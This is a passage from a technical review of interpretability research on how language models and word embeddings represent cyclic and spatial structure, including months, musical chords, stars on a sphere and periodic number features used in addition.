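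The two accounts also explain the bends differently. Modell and colleagues suggest that the bends are useful. A later layer can easily read off a value x from a nearly straight line of activations, but if the curve also bends in proportion to x², the layer can read off any quadratic function of x. In Karkada and colleagues' account, the bends follow from the text whether or not anything uses them. The Wikipedia embeddings support this second view, because they have the same ripples but no later layers that could use them. A language model may still use bends that come from the text.

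### Lack of space, or a task

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) also trace the month circle to co-occurrence, but in their account it depends on the model having fewer dimensions than words. They trained autoencoders to compress and rebuild lists of which of 10,000 words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia text. With only 1,000 dimensions, the words have to share directions, so the presence of one word affects the estimates for others. This interference helps if the words tend to appear together. For example, "December" raises the estimate for "Christmas", which is usually right. The autoencoder's representations of the months formed a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they tend to appear with.

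In a simpler experiment with twelve artificial features correlated in a cycle, the autoencoder arranged the features in a circle only when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature its own direction. Word2vec-style embeddings differ because their inner products have to match the co-occurrence matrix, regardless of the number of dimensions. An autoencoder only has to reconstruct its input, so with enough dimensions it can store related words separately.

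Cyclic statistics therefore aren't enough to produce a circle, because the training objective and the available space also matter. Language models have to compress their vocabulary. Gemma 2 2B, for instance, fits 256,000 tokens into 2,304 dimensions. But compression doesn't affect every group of words equally. As Prieto and colleagues enlarged their autoencoder, the months stopped forming a circle, while the Roman numerals from I to X stayed in order.

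Prieto and colleagues also showed that a map can arise without co-occurrence, because a task requires it. They trained a small network to predict the direction from one US city to another, using the 1,000 largest cities. Each pair appeared only once, so no two cities were associated more than any others. A linear probe could still recover the coordinates of cities it hadn't trained on, with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the directions that encoded coordinates lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%.

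A map or circle in a language model's activations could therefore come from either source. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement matches how often the items occur together. It does for the months in Wikipedia, which supports a statistical origin for their circle. This match doesn't show whether a model also computes with the circle, and Llama-3.1-8B mostly uses ordinary addition instead.

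### Layouts learned within a prompt

A language model can also form such layouts while reading a single prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) arranged 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B long sequences of words from random walks on the grid, so each word was a neighbour of the one before. After enough steps, the model's average activations for the words also formed a grid, and the model assigned most of its probability to neighbours of the current word.

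Karkada and colleagues conjecture that the model calculates co-occurrence statistics from the prompt and then does something like the factorisation behind word embeddings. Their theory reproduces one detail of the layouts, that the grid looks right at the centre but is distorted at the edges. But Park and colleagues attribute the distortion to the walks visiting central words more often, so this detail doesn't show which explanation is right.

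*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler mechanism, which uses two kinds of attention heads. Previous-token heads copy information from each token to the next. Induction heads find earlier occurrences of the current word and predict whatever followed them. In a random walk, any word that has followed the current one before is a valid next step, so a model can do the task without a map.

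The grid alone is not enough for the model to do the task well. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads reduced accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40, although the grid remained visible in the activations. Switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads reduced accuracy to about 0.30 and broke up the grid. Switching off 32 random heads reduced accuracy only to about 0.85.

Previous-token heads could produce the grid as a side effect, because they mix each word's activations with those of a neighbour. In a toy version, 16 random vectors showed no pattern, but the grid appeared after each vector was added to the average of its neighbours.

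The shift argument explains why this works for words on a ring. If the original vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, then after mixing, each vector has an inner product of 1.5 with itself, 1 with each neighbour, 0.25 with words two steps away and 0 with words further off (on a ring of at least five words). These values depend only on distance around the ring, so the components are waves, and the slowest come first. This supports a statistical origin for the layout, but the process is much simpler than factorising a matrix.

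The toy model doesn't explain why the grid takes so long to appear, since previous-token heads are active from the start of the prompt. There is also evidence that models do more than copy. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) tested a model on a six-by-six grid, using short walks that weren't in the prompt. The model still distinguished neighbours from other words when the prompt was long enough. Park and colleagues found, in a preliminary test, that changing the activations along the grid's main components affected the model's predictions. However, *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that models form such layouts but have difficulty using them for other purposes.

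Park and colleagues also tested words whose arrangement the model had already learned in training. They put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order and gave the model pairs of neighbours from it. With enough examples, the model's predictions followed the scrambled order. The first two principal components still showed the usual weekly circle, while the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth, so a plot of only the first two would have missed it.

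## Musical chords and the night sky

Two shifts of a calendar give the same result in either order, but order matters when you turn a melody upside down and raise its pitch. It also matters when you rotate a globe about two different axes. In October 2026, Storan and colleagues applied their theorem to two families of words with symmetries of this second kind, words for musical chords and words for stars. The evidence is much stronger for chords than for stars.

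### The general theorem

The theorem assumes that exactly one transformation carries any given word to any other, so we can pick one of the n words as a starting point and label each word by the transformation that carries the starting word to it. Because the co-occurrence table M is invariant under the group, M(g, h) depends only on g⁻¹h, so we can write it as C(g⁻¹h).

The shift argument then carries over, with matrices in place of numbers. For an irrep ρ of dimension d, multiply each matrix ρ(k) by the number C(k) and add up the results. This gives one d×d matrix. Let u be an eigenvector of that matrix, with eigenvalue λ. Multiplying the table by the list of vectors ρ(h)u gives

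Σₕ C(g⁻¹h) ρ(h)u = ρ(g) Σₖ C(k) ρ(k)u = λ ρ(g)u,

where k stands for g⁻¹h. Each of the d coordinates of ρ(g)u, read off for all n words in turn, is therefore an eigenvector of M. With a suitable choice of axes, the embedding coordinates of the word g are

√(λd/n) · ρ(g)ₐₛ, for a = 1, …, d,

where ρ(g)ₐₛ is the entry in row a and column s of the irrep's matrix.

The text affects the result only through C. C determines λ, which ranks the irreps and sets their size, and u, which selects a column. For a cycle, each irrep is a single complex number, so there is no column to select. A group whose transformations don't commute has some irreps that are larger matrices, so the group alone determines less of the shape.

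### Transposing and inverting chords

Western music divides the octave into twelve semitones, numbered here from 0 (C) to 11 (B) around a clock. A major triad is a chord made of a root note and the notes 4 and 7 semitones above it, so C major is {0, 4, 7}. A minor triad has the notes 3 and 7 semitones above its root. There are twelve of each, one for every root note.

Transposition adds a fixed number to every note, while inversion subtracts every note from a fixed number, both modulo 12. For example, subtracting the notes of C major from 0 gives {0, 8, 5}, which is F minor. Crans, Fiore and Satyendra (2007) explain in *Musical Actions of Dihedral Groups* that the twelve transpositions and twelve inversions together form the symmetry group of a regular twelve-sided polygon. For any two triads, exactly one of these 24 operations turns the first into the second, as the theorem requires.

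If chord statistics are invariant under transposition, C major and G major are as strongly associated as D major and A major. Invariance under inversion adds one requirement, that two minor triads are as strongly associated as two major triads the same distance apart.

The group has four one-dimensional irreps, which hardly appear in the chord data, and five two-dimensional ones, numbered h = 1 to 5. For each h, the theorem predicts planes in which the major triads lie on a circle, with a step of 30h degrees per semitone. The minor triads lie on a circle of the same radius, offset by an angle that depends on the music. When h = 1, triads a semitone apart are neighbours. When h = 5, each semitone is a step of 150 degrees, so a fifth, which is seven semitones, is a step of 1,050 degrees, or 30 degrees short of three full turns. Triads a fifth apart are therefore neighbours, which gives the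 circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory.

### Bach's chorales

Storan and colleagues extracted 24,374 chords from 371 chorales by Johann Sebastian Bach. Major and minor triads made up 78% of them. The researchers counted how often each pair of triads appeared within three chords of each other. The group-averaged table of these counts explained 82.2% of the variance in the original table. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close to that score.

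Transposition alone explained 0.830 of the variance. It leaves 26 values free: seven for pairs of major triads, seven for pairs of minor triads and twelve for mixed pairs. Adding inversion merges the two sets of seven, which leaves 19 values, and it reduced the explained variance by only 0.008.

The first two components of the embeddings formed the circle of fifths. The cosine similarity between a chord's predicted and actual positions averaged 0.98, against 0.40 with shuffled labels. The next two planes came from the irreps with h = 2 and h = 3, and the predictions fitted them less well, at 0.94 and 0.80. If we count in fifths instead of semitones, the three planes are waves with one, two and three cycles around the circle. The chords therefore follow the same pattern as the months, with the slowest waves first, provided that "near" means a fifth apart. We can't infer this meaning of "near"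 from the symmetry group, because the group is equally consistent with a circle of semitones.

The score of 0.98 mainly measures how symmetric the table is, because the predicted offset came from the same table as the embeddings and the researchers rotated the prediction to fit. The Wikipedia comparison by Karkada and colleagues has the same limitation.

The circle was also well known. *Chord Embeddings* (Lahnala, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2021) found it in word2vec embeddings trained on 88,874 songs from a guitar website. *The Circle of Fifths as Latent Geometry in Bach's Well-Tempered Clavier* (Sadek and Bakarji, 2026) found that an autoencoder trained on Bach's keyboard music arranged the keys in the same way. The theorem adds an explanation that researchers can test against others.

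### Choosing among rival symmetries

Storan and colleagues compared their hypothesis with seven others, including one that assumes no symmetry. Each hypothesis specifies which entries of the table should be equal.

| Hypothesis | What it requires | Free values | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No symmetry | Nothing | 300 | 1 (by definition) |
| Transposition only | Moving both triads by the same interval changes nothing | 26 | 0.830 |
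| Transposition and inversion | Also, minor pairs behave like major pairs | 19 | 0.822 |
| One circle of 24 | Major and minor triads alternate evenly around a circle | 13 | 0.699 |
| Merged relatives | Each major triad is interchangeable with its relative minor, such as C major with A minor | 7 | 0.632 |
| PLR | Three swaps between major and minor triads change nothing | 19 | 0.442 |
| Two separate circles | All major–minor pairs are equally associated | 15 | 0.440 |
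| Conjugacy classes | As for transposition and inversion, but major–minor pairs take only two values | 9 | 0.435 |

The PLR hypothesis is the most instructive. It comes from three operations that the nineteenth-century theorist Hugo Riemann studied, each of which changes one note of a triad. P swaps C major with C minor, L swaps it with E minor, and R swaps it with A minor. Crans and colleagues show that these swaps generate a group with the same structure as the transpositions and inversions. The PLR hypothesis therefore has the same irreps and leaves the same number of values free, but it explains barely half as much of the variance as the hypothesis based on transpositions and inversions.

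The difference is in how the group acts on the chords. Applying R and then L sends C major to F major, but sends A minor to E minor. PLR symmetry would therefore require C major and A minor, which share two notes, to be as strongly associated as F major and E minor, which share none. Knowing the right group is not enough to make a prediction, as researchers also found with multiplication modulo a prime.

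Karkada and colleagues assume that association depends only on distance, and the conjugacy-class hypothesis is the closest equivalent for this group. For chords, it would give C major the same strength of association with six of the twelve minor triads, and a single, possibly different, strength with the other six. The hypothesis scored low, which suggests that associations can be invariant under a group even when they don't depend only on distance in this stricter sense.

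A hypothesis with more free values can fit a table better just because it is more flexible, so the researchers also tested predictions on new music. They fitted each hypothesis to half of the chorales and used it to predict the embeddings of the other half. The table with no symmetry imposed did best, followed closely by transposition alone and transposition with inversion.

The symmetry helped more when there was less music to learn from. When trained on only 12 chorales, the hypothesis with both transposition and inversion reached a cosine similarity of 0.892, the highest of the eight. The table with no symmetry needed about 50 chorales to match it. This is expected if the symmetry is approximately right, because averaging equivalent pairs reduces the noise in each count.

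Storan and colleagues conclude that transposition with inversion is the strictest symmetry the chorales reliably follow. The case for transposition is strong, but the case for inversion is weaker because it depends on removing seven free values with little loss of accuracy, and the relabelling test probably couldn't detect its absence. Still, the procedure would work for any table with several plausible symmetries. It includes stricter and looser versions of the favoured hypothesis, counts the free values in each, and compares their predictions on new data at several sample sizes.

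### Making the symmetry exact

Storan and colleagues calculated their chord embeddings from the table. In *Emergent Tonal Structure in Learned Chord Embeddings*, Ebrahimzadeh, Bernardes and Stober (2026) instead trained word2vec-style embeddings on Beethoven piano sonatas and Beatles songs. They trained one set on the original pieces and another on those pieces in all twelve transpositions. Adding the transpositions makes transposition symmetry exact in the training data, so comparing the two sets comes close to an experiment on the symmetry.

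If the theory is right, the circle of fifths should become more regular, and it did. The researchers measured regularity by how often a triad's two nearest neighbours of the same type were the two triads a fifth away.

| Training data | Major triads | Minor triads |
|---|---|---|
| Beethoven, original | 98% | 77% |
| Beethoven, all transpositions | 100% | 100% |
| Beatles, original | 73% | 75% |
| Beatles, all transpositions | 100% | 96% |

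Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues also compared each triad's eight nearest neighbours before and after transposing everything. In the embeddings trained on the original pieces, the overlap was 0.61 for Beethoven and 0.48 for the Beatles, where 1 means identical neighbours, so the symmetry in real music is only partial. With transpositions added to the training data, the overlap rose to 0.88 and 0.79. They point out that some of this gain arises because the augmented data are symmetric by construction. They gave both versions about the same amount of training, but the augmented version had more varied examples, which may also have helped.

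The shuffling tests support the co-occurrence explanation more directly. Shuffling the chords within each sequence preserved the circle of fifths, while shuffling chords across the whole collection largely destroyed the separation between keys. The circle therefore depends mostly on which chords appear in the same sequence and much less on their exact order.

The guitar songs suggest one reason why the symmetry is imperfect. All keys are equivalent under transposition, but guitarists use some more than others. Lahnala and colleagues found that common pairs of relative chords, such as G major and E minor, were close together, while rarer pairs, such as A♭ major and F minor, were further apart. They also noticed that chords that are hard to play tend to be rare.

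### ChordBERT

Storan and colleagues looked for the same structure in a transformer, which the theorem doesn't cover. They used ChordBERT, a small model that predicts hidden chords from the chords around them. In *Modeling Stylistic Co-evolution in Symbolic Music Heritage Collections* (2026), He, Smirnov and Li developed ChordBERT to study the history of musical style. They trained it on 679,807 chord progressions, mostly from contemporary and popular music.

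Storan and colleagues gave ChordBERT the 371 chorales and averaged its activations for each triad. In the third layer, the triads again formed a circle of fifths. The average cosine similarity with the prediction was 0.91, against 0.29 with shuffled labels.

Two choices weaken this result. The researchers picked the third layer because its leading components already belonged largely to the irrep behind the circle of fifths. They also derived the prediction from similarities between ChordBERT's own activations, not from its training data. The result therefore shows that the activations in that layer are nearly symmetric, but not that the statistics of popular songs made them so.

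The pattern could also have come from the chorales. Attention mixes information from nearby chords into each chord's activations, so averaging those activations over the chorales could reproduce Bach's co-occurrence statistics even if the model had learned no circle. Attention heads that copy the previous word can create a grid in much the same way. Repeating the test with single chords, or with chords in random combinations, would help separate what the model learned in training from what it got from the input.

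### Stars on a sphere

Berdnikov and Liokumovich (July 2026) reported in *Sky sphere representation in language models* that several large language models represent the night sky as a sphere. They used 188 objects: the 85 brightest stars, the 88 official constellations, and 15 others such as galaxies and nebulae. They put each name into 25 prompts about its neighbours, such as "the closest constellation to X is", and recorded the residual stream at the last token.

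They then trained a linear probe to predict an object's position on the sphere from the top eight principal components. To test it, they left out one object at a time and predicted its position from the others. In six of the seven models, all except OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the best layers gave an R² between 0.65 and 0.85, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. A typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees, so in those six models the probe usually found roughly the right part of the sky.

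Berdnikov and Liokumovich also checked whether the models used a flat map. Astronomers give positions in coordinates like longitude and latitude, and the celestial longitude jumps from 360 degrees back to 0. On a flat map, stars on either side of that line would be far apart. The distances between activations showed no sign of such a gap. A three-dimensional map, with nearer stars closer to the centre, didn't fit either.

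However, the sphere depends heavily on the prompt. With more general prompts, such as "the temperature of X is", the top eight components contained almost no information about position. The researchers chose the final prompts partly because questions about close neighbours in the night sky worked better than broader ones.

It is also unclear what the models use the sphere for. When the researchers asked directly for coordinates, the models capable of extended reasoning placed most stars and other non-constellation objects within one degree of their true positions. Even gpt-oss-120b, in which the sphere was barely present, was this accurate for over 70% of them, so the precise positions must come from something other than the sphere.

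### Waves on a sphere

A spherical harmonic is the sphere's equivalent of a sine or cosine wave on a circle. The simplest, of degree 0, is constant. The three of degree 1 are the coordinates x, y and z of a point on the sphere. Each is positive on one half of the sphere and negative on the other. The five of degree 2 include xy and x² − y². They divide the sphere into more regions and have the same value at opposite points. In general, degree ℓ has 2ℓ + 1 harmonics. Rotating the sphere turns each harmonic into a mixture of harmonics of the same degree, so each degree forms one irrep of the rotation group.

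Many different rotations carry one star to another, so the theorem for chords doesn't apply directly. Storan and colleagues proved a separate version for points on a sphere. Suppose the association between two stars depends only on the angle between them, and call it C(t), where t is the cosine of that angle. Each embedding coordinate is then a spherical harmonic multiplied by √c_ℓ, where

c_ℓ = ½ ∫ C(t) P_ℓ(t) dt, with t running from −1 to 1.

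Here P_ℓ is a standard polynomial, with P₁(t) = t and P₂(t) = (3t² − 1)/2. If C(t) = t, then c₁ = 1/3 and every other c_ℓ is zero, so the stars form a perfect sphere in three dimensions. If C(t) = t + 0.6t², association falls faster between close neighbours and flattens towards the far side of the sky. Then c₂ = 0.08, and the five degree-2 coordinates are about half as large as those of degree 1. So a sphere in the first three components should usually come with further, smaller components in a definite order.

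Berdnikov and Liokumovich looked only for the sphere, which is the degree-1 part. Storan and colleagues re-examined the pair's released activations and found the higher harmonics in order of degree in five of the seven models. The table also shows how much of the variation in similarity between objects is explained by the angle between them.

| Model | Explained by angle | Harmonics in order? |
|---|---|---|
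| Qwen3-235B | 0.58 | Yes |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.49 | Yes |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.48 | Yes |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.44 | Mostly |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.40 | Mostly |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.24 | Borderline |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.07 | No |

In Mistral Large 2, the leading components were mainly of degree 1, then degree 2, then degree 3. The degree 1 and degree 2 blocks had roughly four components each, not the predicted three and five, partly because one direction separated stars from constellations. After the researchers aligned the prediction with the activations, the average cosine similarity was 0.92 for degree 1 and 0.73 for degree 2. Shuffling the objects lowered these averages to 0.12 and 0.17.

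This is a success for the theory, since nobody had reported the degree-2 and degree-3 structure before. It supports the geometric claim that the similarity between activations depends largely on angle, but it doesn't show why.

The prompts are another possible cause, besides co-occurrence in the training text. The correct answer to a prompt that ends "the closest constellation to X is" is a neighbour of X, and the activations at the last token help determine the model's answer. Two stars that are close together have many of the same neighbours, so their prompts have similar answers. That could make the similarity of their activations depend on the angle between them, regardless of how often their names appear together in text. It would also explain why the sphere nearly vanishes from the leading components when the prompt is about temperature. Prieto and colleagues had already shown, with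 US cities, that a task can produce a map without co-occurrence.

### The star guides

Storan and colleagues looked for evidence of the co-occurrence explanation in books. For each of 24 public-domain works on astronomy, they measured the correlation between how strongly two objects were associated and the cosine of the angle between them. They kept the four books whose correlation was significant at the 5% level. All four, including *A Field Book of the Stars* (1907), contain tours of the sky that direct the reader from one object to the next. Together they have 131,000 words and mention 39 objects often enough to use.

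The embeddings from these books formed a rough sphere. The average cosine similarity with the true positions was 0.55, against 0.22 with shuffled positions.

The way the books were selected makes this result hard to interpret. With 24 books and a 5% threshold, about one would pass by chance. The four that passed had p-values of about 0.01 or less, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them. The more serious problem is that the selection test favours the result itself. The cosine of the angle is exactly the pattern that produces degree-1 harmonics, so choosing books that correlate with it favours those whose embeddings form a sphere. Shuffling positions after choosing the books doesn't correct for this.

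Degree-2 harmonics are a somewhat fairer check because the selection test doesn't screen for them, but they provide only weak evidence. Their average similarity was 0.39, compared with 0.27 for shuffled positions, and 5% of shuffles scored 0.35 or more.

General text showed no effect. In 17 million words of Wikipedia, about 130 times as much text as the four guides, the correlation with the cosine of the angle was 0.01. Storan and colleagues attribute this to names with other meanings, such as the star Mimosa, which is also the name of a plant. A language model can use context to tell these meanings apart, as Gemma 2 2B does with "May", but a simple co-occurrence table can't. The explanation is plausible, but it means the theory can't predict the sphere from ordinary word counts, though it can make such a prediction for the months.

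Storan and colleagues argue that the books' fit is modest because there are so few of them. To test this, they assumed that the relationship they had fitted between association and angle in the books held exactly, and simulated word counts for collections of different sizes. At the books' actual size, 90% of simulations scored between 0.27 and 0.56, which puts the observed 0.55 near the top of that range. The simulations reached Mistral Large 2's score of 0.92 at 32 to 64 times that size, or roughly 4 to 8 million words of star guides, and a large language model's training data could well include that much.

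The simulation shows that a weak fit is compatible with spherical symmetry. It can't show that the symmetry is there, because it assumes the symmetry. A better test would be to collect several million words from observing guides, choosing the guides by genre without checking them against the positions of the stars, and see whether the fit improves as the simulation predicts.

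## Periodic features in number tokens

Language models represent whole numbers with patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The small networks trained to add modulo 113 also learned repeating patterns, but their task was cyclic. Ordinary numbers don't wrap around, since 999 + 1 is 1,000. The periods in language models come from decimal notation and from how people use numbers.

People use round numbers far more often than other numbers. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) counted numbers in a billion words of web text. Twelve numbers (20, 30, 40, 45, 50, 60, 70, 75, 80, 90, 95 and 100) each appeared at least twice as often as any of their four nearest neighbours. This pattern stays roughly the same if every number is moved up by ten, but not if every number is moved up by one. A pattern that repeats exactly every ten numbers is a constant plus waves that complete one to five cycles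 every ten numbers, so the only possible periods are 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. On the 113-hour clock, by contrast, the task didn't favour any of the 56 frequencies.

To look for these waves, researchers put the number embeddings in order, starting from 0, treat each coordinate as a signal, and take its Fourier transform. A spike at period 10 means a wave repeating every ten numbers is much stronger than waves of similar period.

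### Adding with waves

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of GPT-2-XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. They found similar patterns in other models. After they fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on sums of two numbers up to 260, it got 99.7% of new sums right.

When the model computes 15 + 93, some layers use slow waves to raise the scores of all numbers near 108. Others use fast waves, with periods of about ten or less, to raise the scores of all numbers that share a remainder with 108, such as every even number. To test this, Zhou and colleagues filtered slow or fast waves out of the outputs of the attention layers and the MLP layers (the layers of neurons that alternate with attention). The table shows the model's accuracy after filtering.

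| Waves removed | From attention layers | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The model's errors also fit the explanation. Without slow waves in the MLP layers, its answers tended to be off by 10, 50 or 100, while without fast waves in the attention layers, they were off by less than 6.

The evidence was less direct for models that the researchers hadn't fine-tuned. GPT-J and Phi-2, two larger open models, had spikes at the same periods, and most of their errors were multiples of 10. All of GPT-4's errors were also multiples of 10, but outsiders can't inspect its activations.

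These periodic features come from pretraining on text. Zhou and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 on addition from scratch, and it reached 54% accuracy. With pretrained number embeddings that were kept fixed during training, it reached 100% in all five runs.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a more complete mechanism for how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add without fine-tuning. They describe a number *a* by its value and by sines and cosines with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, on which each number has both a height and an angle. In their account of GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the last token, MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for *a* + *b*, and later layers read off the answer. This is the rotation method from modular addition with a linear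 term added to track size.

To test the helix, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the activations for that number with the fitted helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 with the real activations. Using the same number of principal components raised it by 6.13, and using a polynomial raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to numbers in a scrambled order had no causal effect. But principal components did better than the helix on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the helix misses something the model uses for those tasks.

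Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which the model combines two helices into one, but they suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities. The irrep account of permutation networks was also weakest at the step that combines the two inputs, and a different description of the same neurons soon appeared.

### Adding with many partial rules

Here too there is a rival account, and it came first. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined individual neurons in four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other properties, such as an even first number. Each adds a little to the score of 158, and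 together they give it the highest score.

In Llama-3-8B, the researchers sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into types of rule. They then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems where the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it usually fell less on other problems. These results show that the neurons matter for the problems their rules cover. However, the researchers chose the types of rule by eye, and counted a neuron as following a rule if its strongest responses overlapped enough with the rule's predictions. They think Fourier features describe only part of a more complicated mechanism.

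The two accounts overlap. A neuron that responds when the answer is a multiple of 5 follows a partial rule, and its activity is also a wave of period 5. The accounts differ mainly on whether such neurons work together.

Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B whose activity repeats with period 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Neurons with the same period write to the same plane of the residual stream, and their outputs add up to a vector whose angle gives the answer to the addition problem modulo that period. Switching off the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. Switching off only the two neurons with period 2 shifted probability from the correct answer to the numbers next to it. The model also uses the 28 neurons for calendar questions.

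This evidence favours the wave account for that layer, though it comes from one model. After the other neurons were switched off, most of the errors were on sums of two large numbers, so the 28 probably don't include all the neurons that track size. The missing ones could be neurons that respond to a range of answers.

Some researchers describe the same computation in terms of digits. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues that models process numbers digit by digit in simple arithmetic, and cites earlier work in which probes recovered each decimal digit but not the exact value. This description is compatible with waves, because a code for the last digit repeats with period 10. But decimal addition also requires carrying, which clock addition does not. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that when a model adds several numbers, its activations form ten clusters, one for each digit, and each cluster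 is subdivided by the amount carried from the previous column.

### Spikes without a model

Spikes alone are poor evidence for any of these mechanisms. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined that had learned from ordinary text, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, non-transformer language models such as Mamba, and the older word embeddings GloVe and FastText. They even found the spikes after replacing each number's embedding with a single value, its frequency in the training text, which can be counted without training a model.

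In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the number embeddings of models from three families and found that the 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all of them. The researchers chose 63 because it was the largest cut-off that gave perfect agreement. Agreement was lower for a random sample of other tokens. If each number appears about as often in one model's training text as in another's, we would expect much of this agreement regardless of what the models do with the numbers.

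Fu and colleagues therefore distinguish two levels. "Spectral convergence" means that the embeddings have spikes at the expected periods. "Geometric convergence" means that a linear probe can also read a number's remainder from its embedding. For period 10, the probe has to sort numbers into ten residue classes, one for each last digit. They score it by

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T),

where T is the period, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They report κ as a percentage. A κ of 85 at period 10 means that the probe gets 86.5% of numbers right.

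### Why a spike is not enough

Suppose there are N numbers, and let Φ be the total power of the waves that repeat every T numbers. Fu and colleagues show that Φ/N equals the variance between the average embeddings of the T residue classes. If Φ is zero, the averages are all the same. A probe fitted by logistic regression, the kind they use, then does best by ignoring the embedding, so it can't beat chance. In this sense a spike is necessary. (Strictly, a boundary placed by hand could still beat chance if the classes had the same average but different spreads.)

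They also prove that a spike isn't sufficient, since Φ can be arbitrarily large while every linear classifier stays arbitrarily close to chance. A simpler example than the one in their proof places eight numbers on a line. Each number's position is the value of a wave that completes one cycle over the whole list, plus 1 if the number is odd.

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
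| Small slow wave | 0.10 | 1.07 | 0 | 0.93 | −0.10 | 0.93 | 0 | 1.07 |
| Large slow wave | 10 | 8 | 0 | −6 | −10 | −6 | 0 | 8 |

In both rows, the odd numbers are 1 higher than the even numbers on average, so the power at period 2 is identical. It also stands out clearly from the power at neighbouring periods. A cut at 0.5 separates odd from even perfectly when the slow wave is small. When the slow wave is large, the order along the line is 4, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 6, then 1 and 7, then 0. Odd and even alternate in this order, so no single cut classifies more than five of the eight numbers correctly. With 1,000 numbers and a large enough slow wave, the best cut would classify 501 correctly.

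The spike measures only how far apart the class averages are, but a probe's success also depends on how widely each class is spread. Let s and S be the smallest and largest variances within the classes along any direction, and let R be the best ratio of between-class to within-class variance that a single direction can achieve. Then

Φ / (N(T − 1)S) ≤ R ≤ Φ / (Ns).

The spectrum determines Φ but not s or S. If s and S are very different, two sets of embeddings with the same spectrum can have very different values of R.

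### Same text, different geometry

Fu and colleagues then trained several models from scratch on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. The models included a transformer and a linear recurrent network called Gated DeltaNet, each with about 300 million parameters, and a somewhat smaller LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network. Recurrent networks read text one token at a time and update a running summary.

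At period 10, the transformer's κ was 85 and the linear recurrent network's was 78, while the LSTM's was at chance. The LSTM had more spectral power at period 10 than the transformer, but its best ratio of between-class to within-class variance was about a hundred times smaller because other variation obscured the wave, as in the second row of the table.

The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the models that scored 85 and 78 were trained with Muon, a recent method for updating weights, while the LSTM was trained with the more common AdamW. With AdamW, the other two models scored 72 and 70, which still leaves a very large gap. Reducing the LSTM from twelve layers to four made no difference. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, raised the LSTM's κ to 39 at period 10 and 85 at period 2.

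All these models learned from the same text, so any statistical symmetry in it was the same for each of them. That symmetry was enough to predict the frequencies, but not whether the remainders would be readable, which depended on a detail of the architecture.

### What the text contributes

Fu and colleagues retrained the transformer under various restrictions to find out which features of the text matter. The probe scores varied, but the spikes were nearly the same every time.

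| Change to training | κ at period 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72 |
| At most two numbers can interact | 53 |
| Context of 8 tokens | 52 |
| No two numbers can interact | 45 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 41 |
| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other documents | 29 |
| Each number resampled at random | Chance |

In the last condition, Fu and colleagues replaced every number with a random one, preserving only how common each number is, so "30 days in June" might become "212 days in June". The spikes remained, so number frequencies alone are enough to produce them. Separable classes also require information about where each number appears, which comes partly from the surrounding words and partly from other numbers.

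Karkada and colleagues traced the circle of months to words that occur together. For numbers, only the separable classes could support a similar explanation, not a spike in the embeddings, because the spike remains when the numbers no longer have any relationship to their context.

In eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, κ was at least 98 at periods 2, 5 and 10. Some of these models had also learned remainders after division by 3 or 7, which decimal notation doesn't obviously explain because the last digit doesn't determine them. For example, κ was nearly 100 at period 3 for Llama-3-8B and 84 at period 7 for DeepSeek-V3.

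### When addition is the only task

Models can also learn separable classes from arithmetic alone, depending on how the tokenizer splits numbers. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on two kinds of addition. In one, numbers had up to nine digits and the tokenizer split them into groups of three. In the other, every number and every sum was below 1,000 and fitted in a single token.

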